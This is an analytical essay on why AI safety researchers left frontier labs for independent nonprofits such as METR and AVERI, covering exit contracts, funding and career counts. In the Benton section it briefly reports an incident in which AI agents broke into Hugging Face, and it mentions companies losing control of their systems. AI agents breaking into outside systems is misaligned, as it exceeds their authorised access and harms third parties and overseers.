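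When he resigned, Brundage did not yet know what he would found. He had never started a nonprofit, thought he might join an existing one, and asked readers for cofounders and fundraising help. He listed six research interests, from the economics of AI to the control of computing hardware. The idea that became AVERI, the auditing nonprofit, was one question within one of those interests: how companies can show that their systems are safe without giving away valuable secrets. The topics listed for the April 2026 podcast *Why AI Needs Independent Auditors, with Miles Brundage* (Rozenshtein and Brundage, 2026) include why he left OpenAI "to build an independent nonprofit". That is broadly true, but it makes the plan sound more settled than it was.

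### Beth Barnes

Barnes left OpenAI in 2022. In a TIME profile published in September 2024, she said that "being an independent voice" had been "a big factor" in her decision. She wanted to talk directly to policymakers and other labs without her own lab's communications staff "having strong opinions" about it.

Like Brundage, she wanted to speak without going through a company. She also wanted to talk to other labs, which would have been harder if she had founded a rival developer, because competitors are wary of each other. Her answer is therefore a reason to work outside all the labs as well as to leave OpenAI. She called it one big factor and did not name the others. When she said this, she had been running an evaluation group for about two years, and her work depended on governments and companies seeing her as independent, so she may have given that motive more weight than it had in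 2022.

In a June 2025 interview with the career advice organization 80,000 Hours, Barnes spoke at greater length about whether people who care about safety should work at AI companies. She thought that those who join to change their colleagues' minds have a poor record, and that many have given up and left. She saw three good reasons to join: being really skilled at institutional politics, putting safety measures into the company's own systems, or being willing to blow the whistle on serious misconduct. Without a particular reason like these, she said, "you should probably not go to a lab".

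Barnes argued for doing alignment research outside the AI companies. She said outside researchers can share their work more easily, and companies adopt it more readily when it doesn't come from a competitor. Inside the companies, she said, security rules slow research down and staff are under pressure to do whatever will get the next model released. She considered open models, which anyone can download and modify, good enough for much of the work. She argued that researchers don't need the very latest models, because research that is much better with this year's models than with last year's will be better still with next year's, so most of its value lies in the future anyway. She also joked about communications staff asking for a blog post to sound "a bit more optimistic", an irritation she had described to TIME.

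All of this is about joining a lab, and she did not discuss why she had not founded one. She came closest when discussing secrecy, saying she had grown sceptical of companies that think "We're the only responsible ones". She found the claim less plausible the more separate labs made it, and a new developer founded for the sake of safety would be making the same claim. But she was speaking about three years after she left OpenAI, and said she had changed her mind on related questions. She also stood to benefit from good arguments against working at the labs. Later in the interview she said METR had trouble hiring technical staff and wondered why it could not find a senior software engineer.

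In a later interview with the podcast Machine Learning Street Talk (The Transcript Desk, *The AI Progress Chart Everyone Is Misreading*), the host tells Barnes that she "left OpenAI to build METR" and asks when she realized that existing evaluations were inadequate. She replies that AI is clearly important and that people could not even agree on what current models were able to do. Her answer explains why she works on evaluations but doesn't show that she resigned for that reason, and METR did not exist under that name until more than a year after she left.

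### Jeffrey Ladish

Ladish is the only one of the five founders who gives no reason for leaving. In his first-person biography at the Foresight Institute, he mentions his consulting job at Anthropic and similar work for dozens of technology companies and charities, but he doesn't explain why the job ended. Filan (2024) introduced him in much the same way in *AI Security with Jeffrey Ladish* in April 2024. The topics listed for that interview include the security of AI companies and Palisade's work, but not his reasons for leaving Anthropic.

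He may have had little to explain, because nobody expects a consultant with many clients to publish a statement when he finishes a job. He went from defending an AI company against hackers to studying AI's ability to hack, which fits the idea that people carried on with what they knew. That is an inference from his career, and he has not given it as a reason.

### Rishub Jain

Jain left Google DeepMind in May 2026, and NDTV Profit carried the news story later that year. After working on AlphaFold, DeepMind's protein-folding system, he joined its safety team in 2023 and began looking for ways people and AI could check models together. In a 2024 paper, he and his colleagues found that combining human and AI oversight caught modestly more problems than AI alone. Some of the team lost interest, but Jain thought there was much more to explore, so he left the team and continued the work in his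 own time, paying for some of the computing himself.

The reporter paraphrases most of this, and Jain's direct quotations are mainly about the work. He said he keeps returning to it because he feels, at a basic level, that people should have some say over how AI develops. This explains his choice of subject more than his resignation.

Jain's other grievances make it harder to tell why he left. He took part in an effort to unionize DeepMind and joined employees warning about military uses of AI. Alex Turner gave similar concerns as his reason for resigning from DeepMind. But the story links Jain's departure to a disagreement about which research was promising, and his cofounder Joshua Jacob said their nonprofit was less focused on specific forms of harm.

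Jain did not set out to start an organization either. He first thought of becoming an independent researcher and mentoring younger scientists, and asked Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, for a small grant to cover expenses. Jake Mendel, who works on grants there, says the funder encouraged Jain to return with a more ambitious proposal. Jain now expects to have more resources for his project at a nonprofit than he had at Google, which was much richer but was not spending its money on his idea.

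### Contracts, courtesy and hindsight

Some founders were freer to speak than others. Barnes wrote in an online comment that she had signed OpenAI's exit agreement, which included a non-disparagement clause forbidding criticism of the company. She had assumed it did not cover reasonable, factual criticism, and she did not remember the threat of financial penalties affecting her decisions. But she thought signing had probably had some effect, because she wanted a reputation for keeping her agreements. She wanted labs to trust her with confidential information, and an evaluator needs that trust more than a forecaster does.

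She thought that three other pressures did more to keep people from criticizing the labs. Ordinary confidentiality agreements cover anything an employee saw inside. Companies can also retaliate informally, for example by losing interest in joint research, enforcing their rules more strictly or making life harder for a critic's former colleagues. And many researchers would rather be neutral experts than campaigners. Given these pressures, Barnes's silence about lost trust in her TIME interview is weak evidence that she still trusted OpenAI.

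Kokotajlo refused the clause and gave the harshest reason of the five. He probably refused it because he wanted to criticize the company, so his case can't show what the others would have said if they had been as free to speak. Even he had confidentiality duties when he spoke to TIME, and outsiders can't check his public judgement of OpenAI against the internal events that led to it.

Brundage wrote before he had left, and Kokotajlo's line was public within about a month of his leaving, when neither had a nonprofit to promote. Barnes gave her reason after building an organization devoted to independent testing. It is more believable because it matches Brundage's, which he gave before AVERI existed. The wish to speak and publish freely is the only explanation that two of the five founders plainly state as their own reason for leaving. Unlike a loss of trust, it is also a reason not to found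 a rival lab.

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after three years of research on how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* that he accused AI companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". Someone who has lost trust in the labs in this way has a reason to stop working for them, but could go on to found an evaluator, campaign for regulation or do something unrelated to AI.

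None of the five explains in these statements why he or she did not start a frontier lab, or mentions lacking the money or the team to do it. Money and teams may still have mattered, because people explaining a career choice rarely list options they never had. Brundage had no need to tell his readers that he was not going to raise several hundred million dollars and hire a group of engineers. The same applies, to a lesser extent, to the fear of adding to a race, which a founder who never considered building models had no reason to mention.

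The table compares each founder's own words with the six candidate explanations. A dash means the founder did not give that reason in the statements above.

| Founder | Needed frontier models of one's own | Feared adding to racing | Wanted independence | Carried on with earlier work | Had or lacked capital and a team | Lost trust in the employer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | – | – | Partly: wanted the freedom to criticize OpenAI | – | – | Yes, his main reason |
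| Miles Brundage | No: accepted losing some inside information | – (criticized racing between countries) | Yes: publishing, impartiality and credibility | Partly: the same policy topics, with more freedom | – | – (advised many people to work at OpenAI) |
| Beth Barnes | No: argued in 2025 that most safety research does not need the latest models | – | Yes, "a big factor" | – | – | – |
| Jeffrey Ladish | – | – | – | – | – | – |
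| Rishub Jain | – | – | – | Yes: continued research that his colleagues doubted | Partly: expected more resources for his project outside | – |

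## Where departing safety staff went: a count of careers

Founders get most of the attention because they publish launch posts and give interviews. Many people who leave a safety job don't start an organization. They join a competitor, go into government, or never say publicly what they did next. If Christiano, Barnes and the other nonprofit founders were unusual among leavers, we can learn little from their reasons about why safety staff end up inside or outside the labs. Counting every leaver whose name and work are public is a partial check on whether the founders were unusual.

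### Who counts

The count covers people who held a staff job in alignment, evaluation, safeguards or the governance of advanced AI at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, and who left for any reason between December 2020 and September 2026. Each person appears once, under the first place they went.

This rule excludes some well-known people. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, worked on pretraining, when a model learns from huge amounts of text, according to The Tribune's *DeepMind AI safety researcher Josh Engels resigns, warns of superintelligence risks*. Zoë Hitzig resigned from OpenAI in February 2026 over its interest in putting ads in ChatGPT. Scripps News grouped her with safety staff and called her a researcher, but did not say what she worked on. Jeffrey Ladish was a consultant. The rule also excludes several engineers and scientists who worked on GPT-3 and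 then went to Anthropic, such as Tom Brown, because they mainly built models.

That leaves 37 people, of whom 31 came from OpenAI, four from Google DeepMind and two from Anthropic. The table gives shares of the 24 people whose first destination is known, and they don't add up to 100% because of rounding.

| First destination | People | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| New developer founded by people who left a lab | Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei, Chris Olah, Jack Clark, Tom Henighan, Danny Hernandez, Amanda Askell (Anthropic); Ilya Sutskever (Safe Superintelligence); Lilian Weng (Thinking Machines) | 9 | 38% |
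| Existing rival lab | Jan Leike, John Schulman, Andrea Vallone (all Anthropic) | 3 | 13% |
| Government institute | Geoffrey Irving, Jade Leung (UK AI Security Institute) | 2 | 8% |
| Founded a nonprofit | Paul Christiano, Beth Barnes, Daniel Kokotajlo, Miles Brundage, Rishub Jain | 5 | 21% |
| Joined a nonprofit or evaluator | Cullen O'Keefe (Institute for Law & AI); Joe Benton, Josh Engels (METR) | 3 | 13% |
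| Other | Leopold Aschenbrenner (investing), Steven Adler (independent writing) | 2 | 8% |
| Not established | William Saunders, Pavel Izmailov, Ryan Lowe, Jan Hendrik Kirchner, Collin Burns, Jeffrey Wu, Jonathan Uesato, Steven Bills, Yuri Burda, Todor Markov, Johannes Heidecke, Alex Turner, Mrinank Sharma | 13 | – |

Half of the 24 went to companies that develop AI models and a third went to nonprofits. No cited statement or news report supports the destinations of Irving, Leung, Aschenbrenner and Adler, or Weng's earlier job as a safety executive at OpenAI, though all are common knowledge in the field. Without those five people, 11 of the 19 went to developers and eight to nonprofits.

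The 13 unknown destinations are a bigger problem. Developers' share of the roster would be 68% if all 13 people went to developers and 32% if none did. The true share is probably closer to 68%. Ten of the 13 left OpenAI in 2024, when Fortune (2024) described Anthropic as the main beneficiary of safety-minded departures. *OpenAI loses safety chief as leadership turnover continues ahead of IPO* (Chang, 2026) mentioned several former OpenAI staff who had already moved to Anthropic. If the ten who left in 2024 did the same, developers took 22 of the 34 people whose destinations would then be known.

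Developers are the most common known destination because seven people left OpenAI for Anthropic in the winter of 2020–21. They left as a group, so their moves are closer to one decision than to seven. Without everyone who left that winter, including Christiano, 16 people with known destinations remain, of whom seven went to nonprofits, five to developers, two into government and two elsewhere.

These numbers are too small for a statistical test, and the sample isn't random. Journalists write about people who protest or start something, so someone who quietly took a job at another software company is likely to be missing. OpenAI's departures have also had far more coverage than other labs'. Gizmodo, for example, kept a running list of safety advocates who left OpenAI after Altman's brief removal. The count can show that several people took this path, but not how likely a departing safety researcher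 is to take it.

### OpenAI's losses in 2024

Daniel Kokotajlo, who quit OpenAI in April 2024, told Fortune that August that nearly half of the company's staff working on the safety of artificial general intelligence had left. He estimated from his own knowledge of the company that about 16 of about 30 people remained (Goldman 2024, *Exodus at OpenAI*). OpenAI's spokesperson defended the company's safety record in general terms.

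The roster roughly matches Kokotajlo's figures, which imply about 14 departures. It has 15 OpenAI safety researchers who left between late 2023 and August 2024, or 16 with O'Keefe, who worked on policy and legal questions. The two counts are not fully independent, because Goldman named ten of those people in the article built around Kokotajlo's interview. Kokotajlo's starting figure of 30 is also plausible, since Leike had earlier put his own team at about 20. But Kokotajlo was counting a group with no official boundary, and he was not a neutral observer of the company he had left.

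Kokotajlo said of the departures, "I think it's just people sort of individually giving up," and added that some of the remaining staff had moved to other teams where they could do similar work. OpenAI's reorganizations may have caused some departures as well as followed others. The company dissolved Leike's team after he left. When Brundage resigned in October 2024, it disbanded his team and moved the work to other departments, according to *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly*. Stan (2026) reported in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* that the company merged safety with research in July 2026, as its head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, was leaving. Nobody has published a similar estimate for Anthropic or Google DeepMind, so we can't tell whether OpenAI loses safety staff faster than they do.

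### Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever

Leike and Sutskever co-led OpenAI's superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems much more capable than people. They left within days of each other in May 2024.

Leike explained his departure publicly, writing that he had long disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's priorities, that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. By the end of the month he was at Anthropic. That choice fits his complaint, because a rival lab could give him more computing power than any nonprofit could in 2024, and managers who said they cared about his subject.

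Sutskever was much more polite than Leike. His farewell message said he was confident that OpenAI would build AGI that was "both safe and beneficial", and that he was leaving for a project that meant a lot to him. A month later he announced Safe Superintelligence. By January 2025 he still had not publicly criticized OpenAI's approach to safety (Nolan, 2025, *Another OpenAI researcher quits*). Rai (2026), in *Another Anthropic researcher warns of AI race risks after quitting*, warned against treating his exit as a resignation over safety alone, since it came out of a wider fight about leadership. Outsiders don't know how sincere his courtesy was. His public statements did not suggest that he would found a competitor, while Leike, who complained openly, joined an existing one.

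John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder, followed Leike to Anthropic in August 2024 to focus on alignment and return to hands-on technical work. He said OpenAI's leaders had been "very committed" to investing in alignment, NBC DFW reported. Within six months he was leaving Anthropic for a start-up led by Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, two people told Fortune (2025). Lilian Weng co-founded the same company, Thinking Machines, and left in July 2026, saying that being a co-founder was affecting her health. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) cited a report that she was returning to OpenAI to work on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems.

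Moves like these make a person's first destination an unreliable guide to their beliefs. Safety staff also work in a job market where people change jobs often, and Anthropic was attracting people who didn't work on safety. The Next Web's *Nobel laureate John Jumper is leaving Google DeepMind for Anthropic* cites industry analyses that give a ratio of nearly 11 to 1 for engineers leaving DeepMind for Anthropic. Andrea Vallone, who led safety research at OpenAI, joined Leike's team at Anthropic after working on GPT-5, according to *An OpenAI safety research lead departed for Anthropic*. She may have moved because of safety, because of Leike, or for the same reasons as the engineers.

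### Joe Benton and Josh Engels

In late August 2026, two safety researchers left different labs for METR within about a week of each other. Joe Benton came from Anthropic's safety team. Josh Engels came from Google DeepMind's AGI safety team, where, according to MATS's *Joshua Engels (Josh)*, he had studied how training shapes a model's behaviour and stress-tested alignment. They are the only people on the roster who left a lab to join an existing evaluator.

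Two weeks after leaving, Benton (2026) argued in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* that competition makes every frontier company spend too little on safety, because falling behind would hurt them too much. He thought it was partly luck that Anthropic had not had an incident as severe as the one in July, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. He wrote that many safety researchers at the labs feel trapped, because less conscientious people will replace them if they stop, and they may take part in enormous harm if they continue.

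He would like to see AI progress held at today's pace instead of speeding up, and thinks the technical means to do this can be built. But the political will is missing, and so is legal protection for companies that agree to hold back together, since such an agreement could now break antitrust law. He doubts that the political will can develop while nobody outside the companies can see what their most advanced systems are doing. A company could lose control of its systems, he wrote, "without the public ever knowing". By joining METR, an evaluator, he hopes to show that independent checks are possible. He also wants companies to disclose how fast their models are improving, report serious incidents and near misses, and let outsiders verify that they meet minimum safety standards.

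This is a more direct case for outside bodies than any of the nonprofit founders gave when they explained why they left. Like the argument in the "right to warn" letter, it applies equally to new and existing developers, since a new developer's models would be just as hidden from the public. Benton was not talking about founding a company. He was also about to join METR, so he had a reason to make evaluation sound important, though he had left a well-funded safety team to go there.

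Engels's case is better evidence on one point, because he said which jobs he had turned down. According to The Tribune, he enjoyed his work at DeepMind and rejected offers from Anthropic and OpenAI. Leike, by contrast, joined a rival lab. Engels believed there was a "terrifying chance" that AI systems would cause immense harm within five years, and that nobody yet knew how to make them safe enough for recursive self-improvement. At METR he plans to study where misalignment comes from and whether current safeguards are good enough. There is no comparable record of what the founders turned down.

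DeepMind's contracts may also affect where its researchers go. Fortune (2025) reported that the company uses noncompete clauses to stop some of them from joining rival firms for six to twelve months. A nonprofit evaluator probably wouldn't count as a rival. None of the three people on the roster who left DeepMind for a known destination went to another lab, but three people are too few to show that the clauses matter. Engels's offers also suggest that rival labs at least thought they could hire him.

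In early 2021, anyone who wanted to test models from outside the labs had to start an organization, because METR did not exist and ARC was one person. By 2026, a researcher could apply for a job doing this. The early founders may have started nonprofits less because of temperament than because they had no other way into the work.

### Former role as a predictor

One of the six explanations is that departing staff kept doing the work they knew. If so, their former jobs should predict where they went.

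Nobody on the roster who had run a large training effort is known to have founded or joined a nonprofit. Dario Amodei and Ilya Sutskever, who had directed research at OpenAI on the scale that frontier models need, both founded developers. Schulman, who had helped found OpenAI, went to one developer and then another. The engineers and scientists left off the roster also fit this pattern. Lempel listed Tom Brown, who led the engineering of GPT-3, among the people who went to Anthropic, along with Sam McCandlish and Jared Kaplan, whom he associated with OpenAI's research on scaling laws.

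The destinations of policy and governance staff are harder to explain this way. Eight of those with known destinations had worked mainly in these areas. Four of them (Daniela Amodei, Jack Clark, Danny Hernandez and Amanda Askell) joined Anthropic at the start. The other four went to the UK government (Leung), the Institute for Law & AI (O'Keefe), the AI Futures Project (Kokotajlo) and AVERI (Brundage). Their jobs were broadly similar, so the job alone can't have decided where they went. The first four left with colleagues who were starting a company and needed policy staff. The others left later and one at a time, and a policy researcher alone can write reports or advise a government but can't train a frontier model.

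Of the remaining 14, who were mostly technical safety researchers, six went to developers, five to nonprofits, one into government and two elsewhere. Within this group, someone's former job would barely help predict where they went. Leike and Benton both worked on alignment inside a lab, but Leike was worried mainly about one company's priorities and Benton about competition among all of them. That difference may be more useful than their roles for predicting where they went.

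Steven Adler, who led safety work at OpenAI, made nearly the same argument as Benton after leaving in late 2024. Even if one lab wants to be responsible, he wrote, others can cut corners to catch up, and this "pushes all to speed up". The nonprofit founders hardly mentioned fear of racing when they explained why they left, but it is central for Adler and Benton, neither of whom founded an organization. Both describe racing as a pressure on the companies, though, and neither says he avoided starting a lab so as not to add to it.

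### Movement from nonprofits into labs

People also move from nonprofits to labs. Kokotajlo, for example, came to OpenAI from nonprofit research. Lempel named him, Leike and the governance researcher Richard Ngo among the people OpenAI hired after the Anthropic split who cared about alignment, so the company rebuilt some of what it had lost. Evan Hubinger, who managed Benton at Anthropic, previously worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Christiano has since joined OpenAI's board.

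Kokotajlo's path suggests that the labs also train people who later work outside them. He told Goldman that he had learned useful things at OpenAI and had probably made a positive difference there, and that his only regret was not leaving sooner. Someone who moves from an outside group to a lab brings experience criticizing or testing that lab.

No public count covers hiring in this direction, so the net flow is unknown. In 2025, Barnes mentioned that METR was having trouble hiring. According to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*, she later told Business Insider that it was still short of researchers even though it had raised money. Benton and Engels were joining METR during this shortage.

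## Money and exit contracts

People explaining a career choice rarely mention what they could not afford, so founders' statements are poor evidence about money. Contracts and budgets are better evidence. OpenAI's exit agreement attached a financial penalty to criticizing the company, and the amounts founders raised give some idea of which ventures they could afford to start.

### How OpenAI's exit agreement worked

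OpenAI paid its staff partly in profit participation units, a kind of equity that gives the holder a share of the company's profits. Employees earn, or vest, their units gradually, and at most companies vested equity is theirs for good. At OpenAI, people who left could lose it. From 2019 to May 2024 the process ran roughly like this:

1. OpenAI let departing employees keep their vested units only if they signed a "general release". Normally that is a document in which both sides give up legal claims against each other, so even someone who had read the terms closely had little reason to worry.
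2. When an employee resigned, OpenAI sent a separation letter with a deadline. The blogger Hasnain quotes its wording from the news site Vox: anyone with vested units had to sign within 60 days "in order to retain such Units".
3. The release went well beyond legal claims. Leavers promised never to make disparaging statements about OpenAI to anyone, and not to interfere with its relationships with employees, suppliers or investors.
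4. They also promised to keep the terms secret "now and forever", so they could not explain why they were silent.
5. Anyone who broke these promises owed OpenAI for all the damage it might suffer, with no upper limit. OpenAI could also shut people out of the yearly sales that were their only chance to turn units into cash.

*Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a 2024 forum post, includes the main clauses of the exit agreement and estimates that more than 500 people may have signed it. The post interprets the ban on interference as covering almost anything that might make OpenAI less valuable, which could include advising a government to regulate it. Jacob Hilton, a former employee who had signed, thought this was a serious misreading and that the clause was only meant to stop people from stealing business relationships. Beth Barnes, who had also signed, later got legal advice that the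 whole agreement was probably unenforceable, but few people would test that in court with most of their savings at stake.

Kelsey Piper, a Vox reporter, revealed the agreement on 17 May 2024. In a passage quoted on software developer Simon Willison's blog, she wrote that it barred former staff from criticizing OpenAI for the rest of their lives, and that even acknowledging the agreement violated it. Sam Altman answered the next day that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. He said he had not known about the provision and was embarrassed by it, according to Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*.

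A few days later Vox published documents that made it harder to believe that Altman hadn't known about the provision. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, had signed the separation letter. He admitted that the provision dated from 2019 and said his team had noticed it about a month earlier. Business Insider reported that Altman had signed incorporation papers, dated 10 April 2023, for the holding company that handles OpenAI's equity, and that those papers gave the company sweeping powers over that equity. Chief executives do sign papers they haven't read closely, so his signature doesn't prove that he knew, but the papers show that the power to cancel equity was in the holding company's founding documents as well as in a form that the human resources staff used.

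OpenAI then dropped the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit papers and released former employees from it "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual", in the company's words, quoted in *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*. Barnes received an email freeing her from two of the provisions but not from the whole agreement, which the two sides could change only in a signed document. Another former employee got a similar email and noticed that the secrecy clause still applied, so announcing the release would break the agreement. OpenAI gave this person permission to mention it when asked. Few former employees spoke up publicly, and some forum users suspected that OpenAI had left many of them bound. Piper disagreed, because about half a dozen former employees she knew had all told her that OpenAI had released them, and she had not heard from anyone it had refused.

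The exception was for mutual clauses, which also bind the company not to disparage the person who left and which usually only senior people can negotiate. Piper said that Ilya Sutskever had such a clause and that Anthropic's leaders probably did too. If so, OpenAI released the nonprofit founders who had signed but kept its agreements with the founders of rival developers. Sutskever's courteous silence about OpenAI could be due to the clause or simply to courtesy. A clause fits Dario Amodei's conduct less well, since in 2026 he publicly accused people at OpenAI of dishonesty. Either he had no such clause, or it had lapsed, or he expected nobody to enforce it.

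### Kokotajlo's equity

Daniel Kokotajlo left in April 2024, when the old terms still applied, and refused to sign. A forum user called simeon_c proposed that funders of AI safety work reward him for this, and another user asked how much he had given up. Kokotajlo replied that the units were hard to value but had probably made up at least 85% of his family's net worth. Asked to clarify, he confirmed that he had given up $85 for every $15 the family still had.

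He wanted to remain free to criticize OpenAI later, but he was not yet sure what he would say and was "a bit scared of media attention". He also did not know whether the sacrifice was worth it.

Other users debated whether he had made the right choice. One asked whether his freedom to speak was worth more than the good he could have done by donating the money. Another answered that anyone who had signed a secret non-disparagement agreement with a major AI company should probably not lead an AI safety organization or work on policy, so signing might have kept him from a career he was well suited to. A third suggested funding a lawsuit against OpenAI instead of compensating him, since a court ruling would protect everyone who left.

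Kokotajlo seems to have kept his equity in the end. OpenAI told former employees in a memo, seen by CNBC and quoted in *OpenAI Fallout*, that it "has not canceled, and will not cancel, any Vested Units", whether or not they had signed. But when he refused to sign, OpenAI's written position was that he would lose his equity, and nothing suggested that the company would back down within weeks.

### Who could afford to speak

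The agreement put more pressure on some people than on others. One person had left OpenAI while it was still purely a nonprofit and had no equity to lose. Another had resigned before any units vested and was never under a non-disparagement agreement. The people with the most to lose had joined after 2019, stayed for several years and had little other wealth, which was probably true of many of the safety staff who left in 2024. Kokotajlo told the forum that his family was "doing fine" without the money. Someone who shared his view of OpenAI but had debts or a sick relative might have signed anyway.

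Barnes's position was different because she did not want to keep the money. In September 2021, while still at OpenAI, she made a legally binding pledge to donate 80% of any equity she had. OpenAI would not let her donate the units directly. She sold them all in 2023, as soon as she could, to reduce any real or apparent conflict of interest with METR's work. By her account, it never occurred to her that the company could take the units back, so the threat to her equity can't explain her restraint.

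The agreement probably hindered people founding a rival developer more than people founding a small nonprofit. A rival developer has to hire experienced colleagues and attract investors, and the clause on interference named OpenAI's employees and investors. A theorist working alone, or a forecaster, has to do neither. Yet Anthropic's founders hired many former OpenAI colleagues and raised money, so if they signed anything similar, it did not stop them.

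Some forum users worried that OpenAI might treat an unfavourable evaluation as disparagement. Hilton doubted this, since people who test models usually avoid attacking companies in order to stay neutral. Barnes had signed and still founded an evaluator. Criticism is a bigger part of some nonprofit work, and Kokotajlo's refusal to sign made more difference to what he did later. He now writes about how AI companies might behave when their systems become very powerful, and the clause would have made every unflattering passage a risk. Still, it would not have pushed him towards founding a lab. For all the founders whose terms are known, the contract affected what they could safely say much more than what they chose to build.

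### The sums raised

The table compares early fundraising by the nonprofits and the rival developers. The last two columns show how many times larger Anthropic's and Safe Superintelligence's first rounds were.

| Organization | Sum | Date | Source | Anthropic's first round, as a multiple | Safe Superintelligence's first round, as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | Over $260,000, from one funder | By July 2022 | Pablo | About 475 | About 3,800 |
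| METR, first large grant | About $17 million | October 2024 | METR | 7 | 59 |
| AVERI | $7.5 million, towards a goal of $13 million | January 2026 | Kahn | 17 | 133 |
| Sampura Research | $6.5 million, plus $4.2 million pledged | 2026 | NDTV Profit | 19 (12 with the pledge) | 154 (93 with the pledge) |
| METR, recent commitments | About $71 million | August 2026 | METR | 1.7 | 14 |
| Anthropic | $124 million | May 2021 | Tech Brew | – | 8 |
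| Safe Superintelligence | $1 billion | September 2024 | News reports | – | – |

These figures are not directly comparable. ARC's comes from Pablo's entry *Alignment Research Center* in the Effective Altruism Forum's wiki and covers only one funder, so ARC's whole budget was larger. METR had existed for about two years, partly as a team inside ARC, when it received its first large grant. According to METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024), that money was its part of about $38 million for Canary, a joint project with the research organization RAND to test AI systems for dangerous capabilities. The companies sold shares to investors who hoped for a profit, while donors to the nonprofits expected no money back.

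Comparing sums raised at about the same time avoids some of these problems. Safe Superintelligence raised $1 billion and METR raised $17 million about a month apart in the autumn of 2024, a ratio of 59 to 1. Three years earlier, the ratio between Anthropic and ARC was several times larger, but ARC had hardly tried to raise money. Christiano expected to hire perhaps two people in 2021, and a quarter of a million dollars is a substantial sum for an organization that size.

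The nonprofits now have much more money. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) said that each of its three main areas of work could use about $5 million in 2026, or $15 million in total. By August 2026 METR had raised around $71 million in commitments in six months, nearly five times as much. This is more than half of what Anthropic started with in 2021, though commitments often cover several years. AVERI is still much smaller. It aims to raise $13 million to pay for 14 staff over two years, or about $460,000 per person per year for salaries and all other expenses. It also has to compete for staff with the companies it wants auditors to examine. Kahn (2026), in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*, writes that these companies often tempt the few qualified people away with lucrative offers.

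Developers' budgets have grown even faster. AI Funding (2026), a newsletter, listed new deals of $15 billion for Anthropic and $5 billion for Safe Superintelligence in August 2026. It gave no details beyond the amounts, so the figures are uncertain. If they are roughly right, METR raised about 0.5% as much in six months as Anthropic raised in one deal.

### Who paid

A few funders paid for most of the nonprofits. Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, made the early grant to ARC, supports AVERI, and funded Sampura's first 18 months. The AI Futures Project gets most of its money from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and one large individual donor, whom it does not name. METR has a longer list of supporters. It received its first large grant through the Audacious Project, a funding initiative housed at TED, and also lists Schmidt Sciences, the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard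 Foundation, individuals from the trading firm Jane Street, and donors who followed the Survival and Flourishing Fund's recommendations. METR refuses donations from employees of frontier labs, whereas AVERI accepts them from current and former non-executive staff.

AVERI's other backers include Halcyon Futures, Fathom, the AI Underwriting Company and Geoff Ralston, a former president of the start-up investor Y Combinator who has also given to METR. The AI Underwriting Company insures AI risks and writes standards, and Brundage told Kahn that it values auditing as a way to check that companies meet those standards. An insurer that expects to rely on audits has a commercial reason to support a think tank that promotes them.

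Several of the same people also invested in Anthropic. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and the main funder of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, led Anthropic's first funding round, according to the company's May 2021 announcement. Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder whose fortune funds Coefficient Giving, and Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google and co-founder of Schmidt Sciences, also took part. Tallinn has therefore funded a rival developer and, through the fund, both METR and the AI Futures Project.

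Sam Bankman-Fried, who later went to prison, funded both Anthropic and ARC. His cryptocurrency businesses invested about $500 million in Anthropic in 2022, and his FTX Foundation gave ARC $1.25 million. After the businesses collapsed, ARC said it would return the grant. The investment was about 400 times the size of the grant, but he hoped to profit from Anthropic, and ARC had far less use for money.

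Founders of nonprofits and founders of companies could approach some of the same wealthy people, who were willing to back both. This overlap weakens the idea that the two groups had separate supporters, with cautious philanthropists backing the nonprofits and ambitious investors backing the companies.

### Could the nonprofit founders have raised a lab's money?

None of the nonprofit founders is publicly known to have tried to raise money for a frontier lab. Their funding requests were modest. Jain at first wanted only a small grant, and Brundage looked for fundraising help before deciding what to found. Donors committed several times what METR had said it could use. They were apparently willing to give more than these founders first requested, so the founders' early budgets reflect what they wanted to do as well as what they could raise.

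Christiano had the best chance of raising more. He had led alignment research at OpenAI, and within weeks of ARC's launch, investors who worried about AI risk put $124 million into Anthropic, which his former collaborators ran. But he would also have needed engineers who could train large models, and most of the people he might have asked were already at Anthropic. It would have been easier to work on frontier models by joining them or staying at OpenAI, without raising any money.

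Barnes, Brundage, Kokotajlo and Jain had weaker prospects of raising money for a frontier lab, because investors want evidence that founders can train a frontier model and none of the four had a public record of running a large training effort. Sutskever did, and he raised $1 billion about three months after announcing a company that had no product and planned none for years. It is therefore hard to tell whether access to capital or former role explains these founders' choices. The experience that attracted investors would have led someone to build models anyway, so the two explanations predict nearly the same choices.

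Lack of money does explain why the rival developers are companies. Greg Brockman wrote in May 2024 that he and Sutskever had raised more for OpenAI as a nonprofit than others thought possible, but "still far less than what was needed", so they had proposed a for-profit structure. The Anthropic co-founder who argued for a nonprofit gave way after considering the constraints, which OpenAI had already faced. A group could hardly have trained frontier models on donations in 2021.

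A shortage of capital explains much less about the nonprofits, because it only stops people who want to do something expensive. Christiano's research needed little money, and Brundage and Kokotajlo could continue their policy and forecasting work cheaply. A better test would be someone who had run large training projects and had investors waiting but still chose to start an evaluator, and none of the founders fits that description.

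## Arguments for and against building one's own models

Anthropic's founders thought training frontier models was a good idea, and the company published its reasons. The nonprofit founders wrote much less about this question, so their side of the argument comes mostly from interviews, resignation posts and the writing of people who left the labs later.

### The case for building

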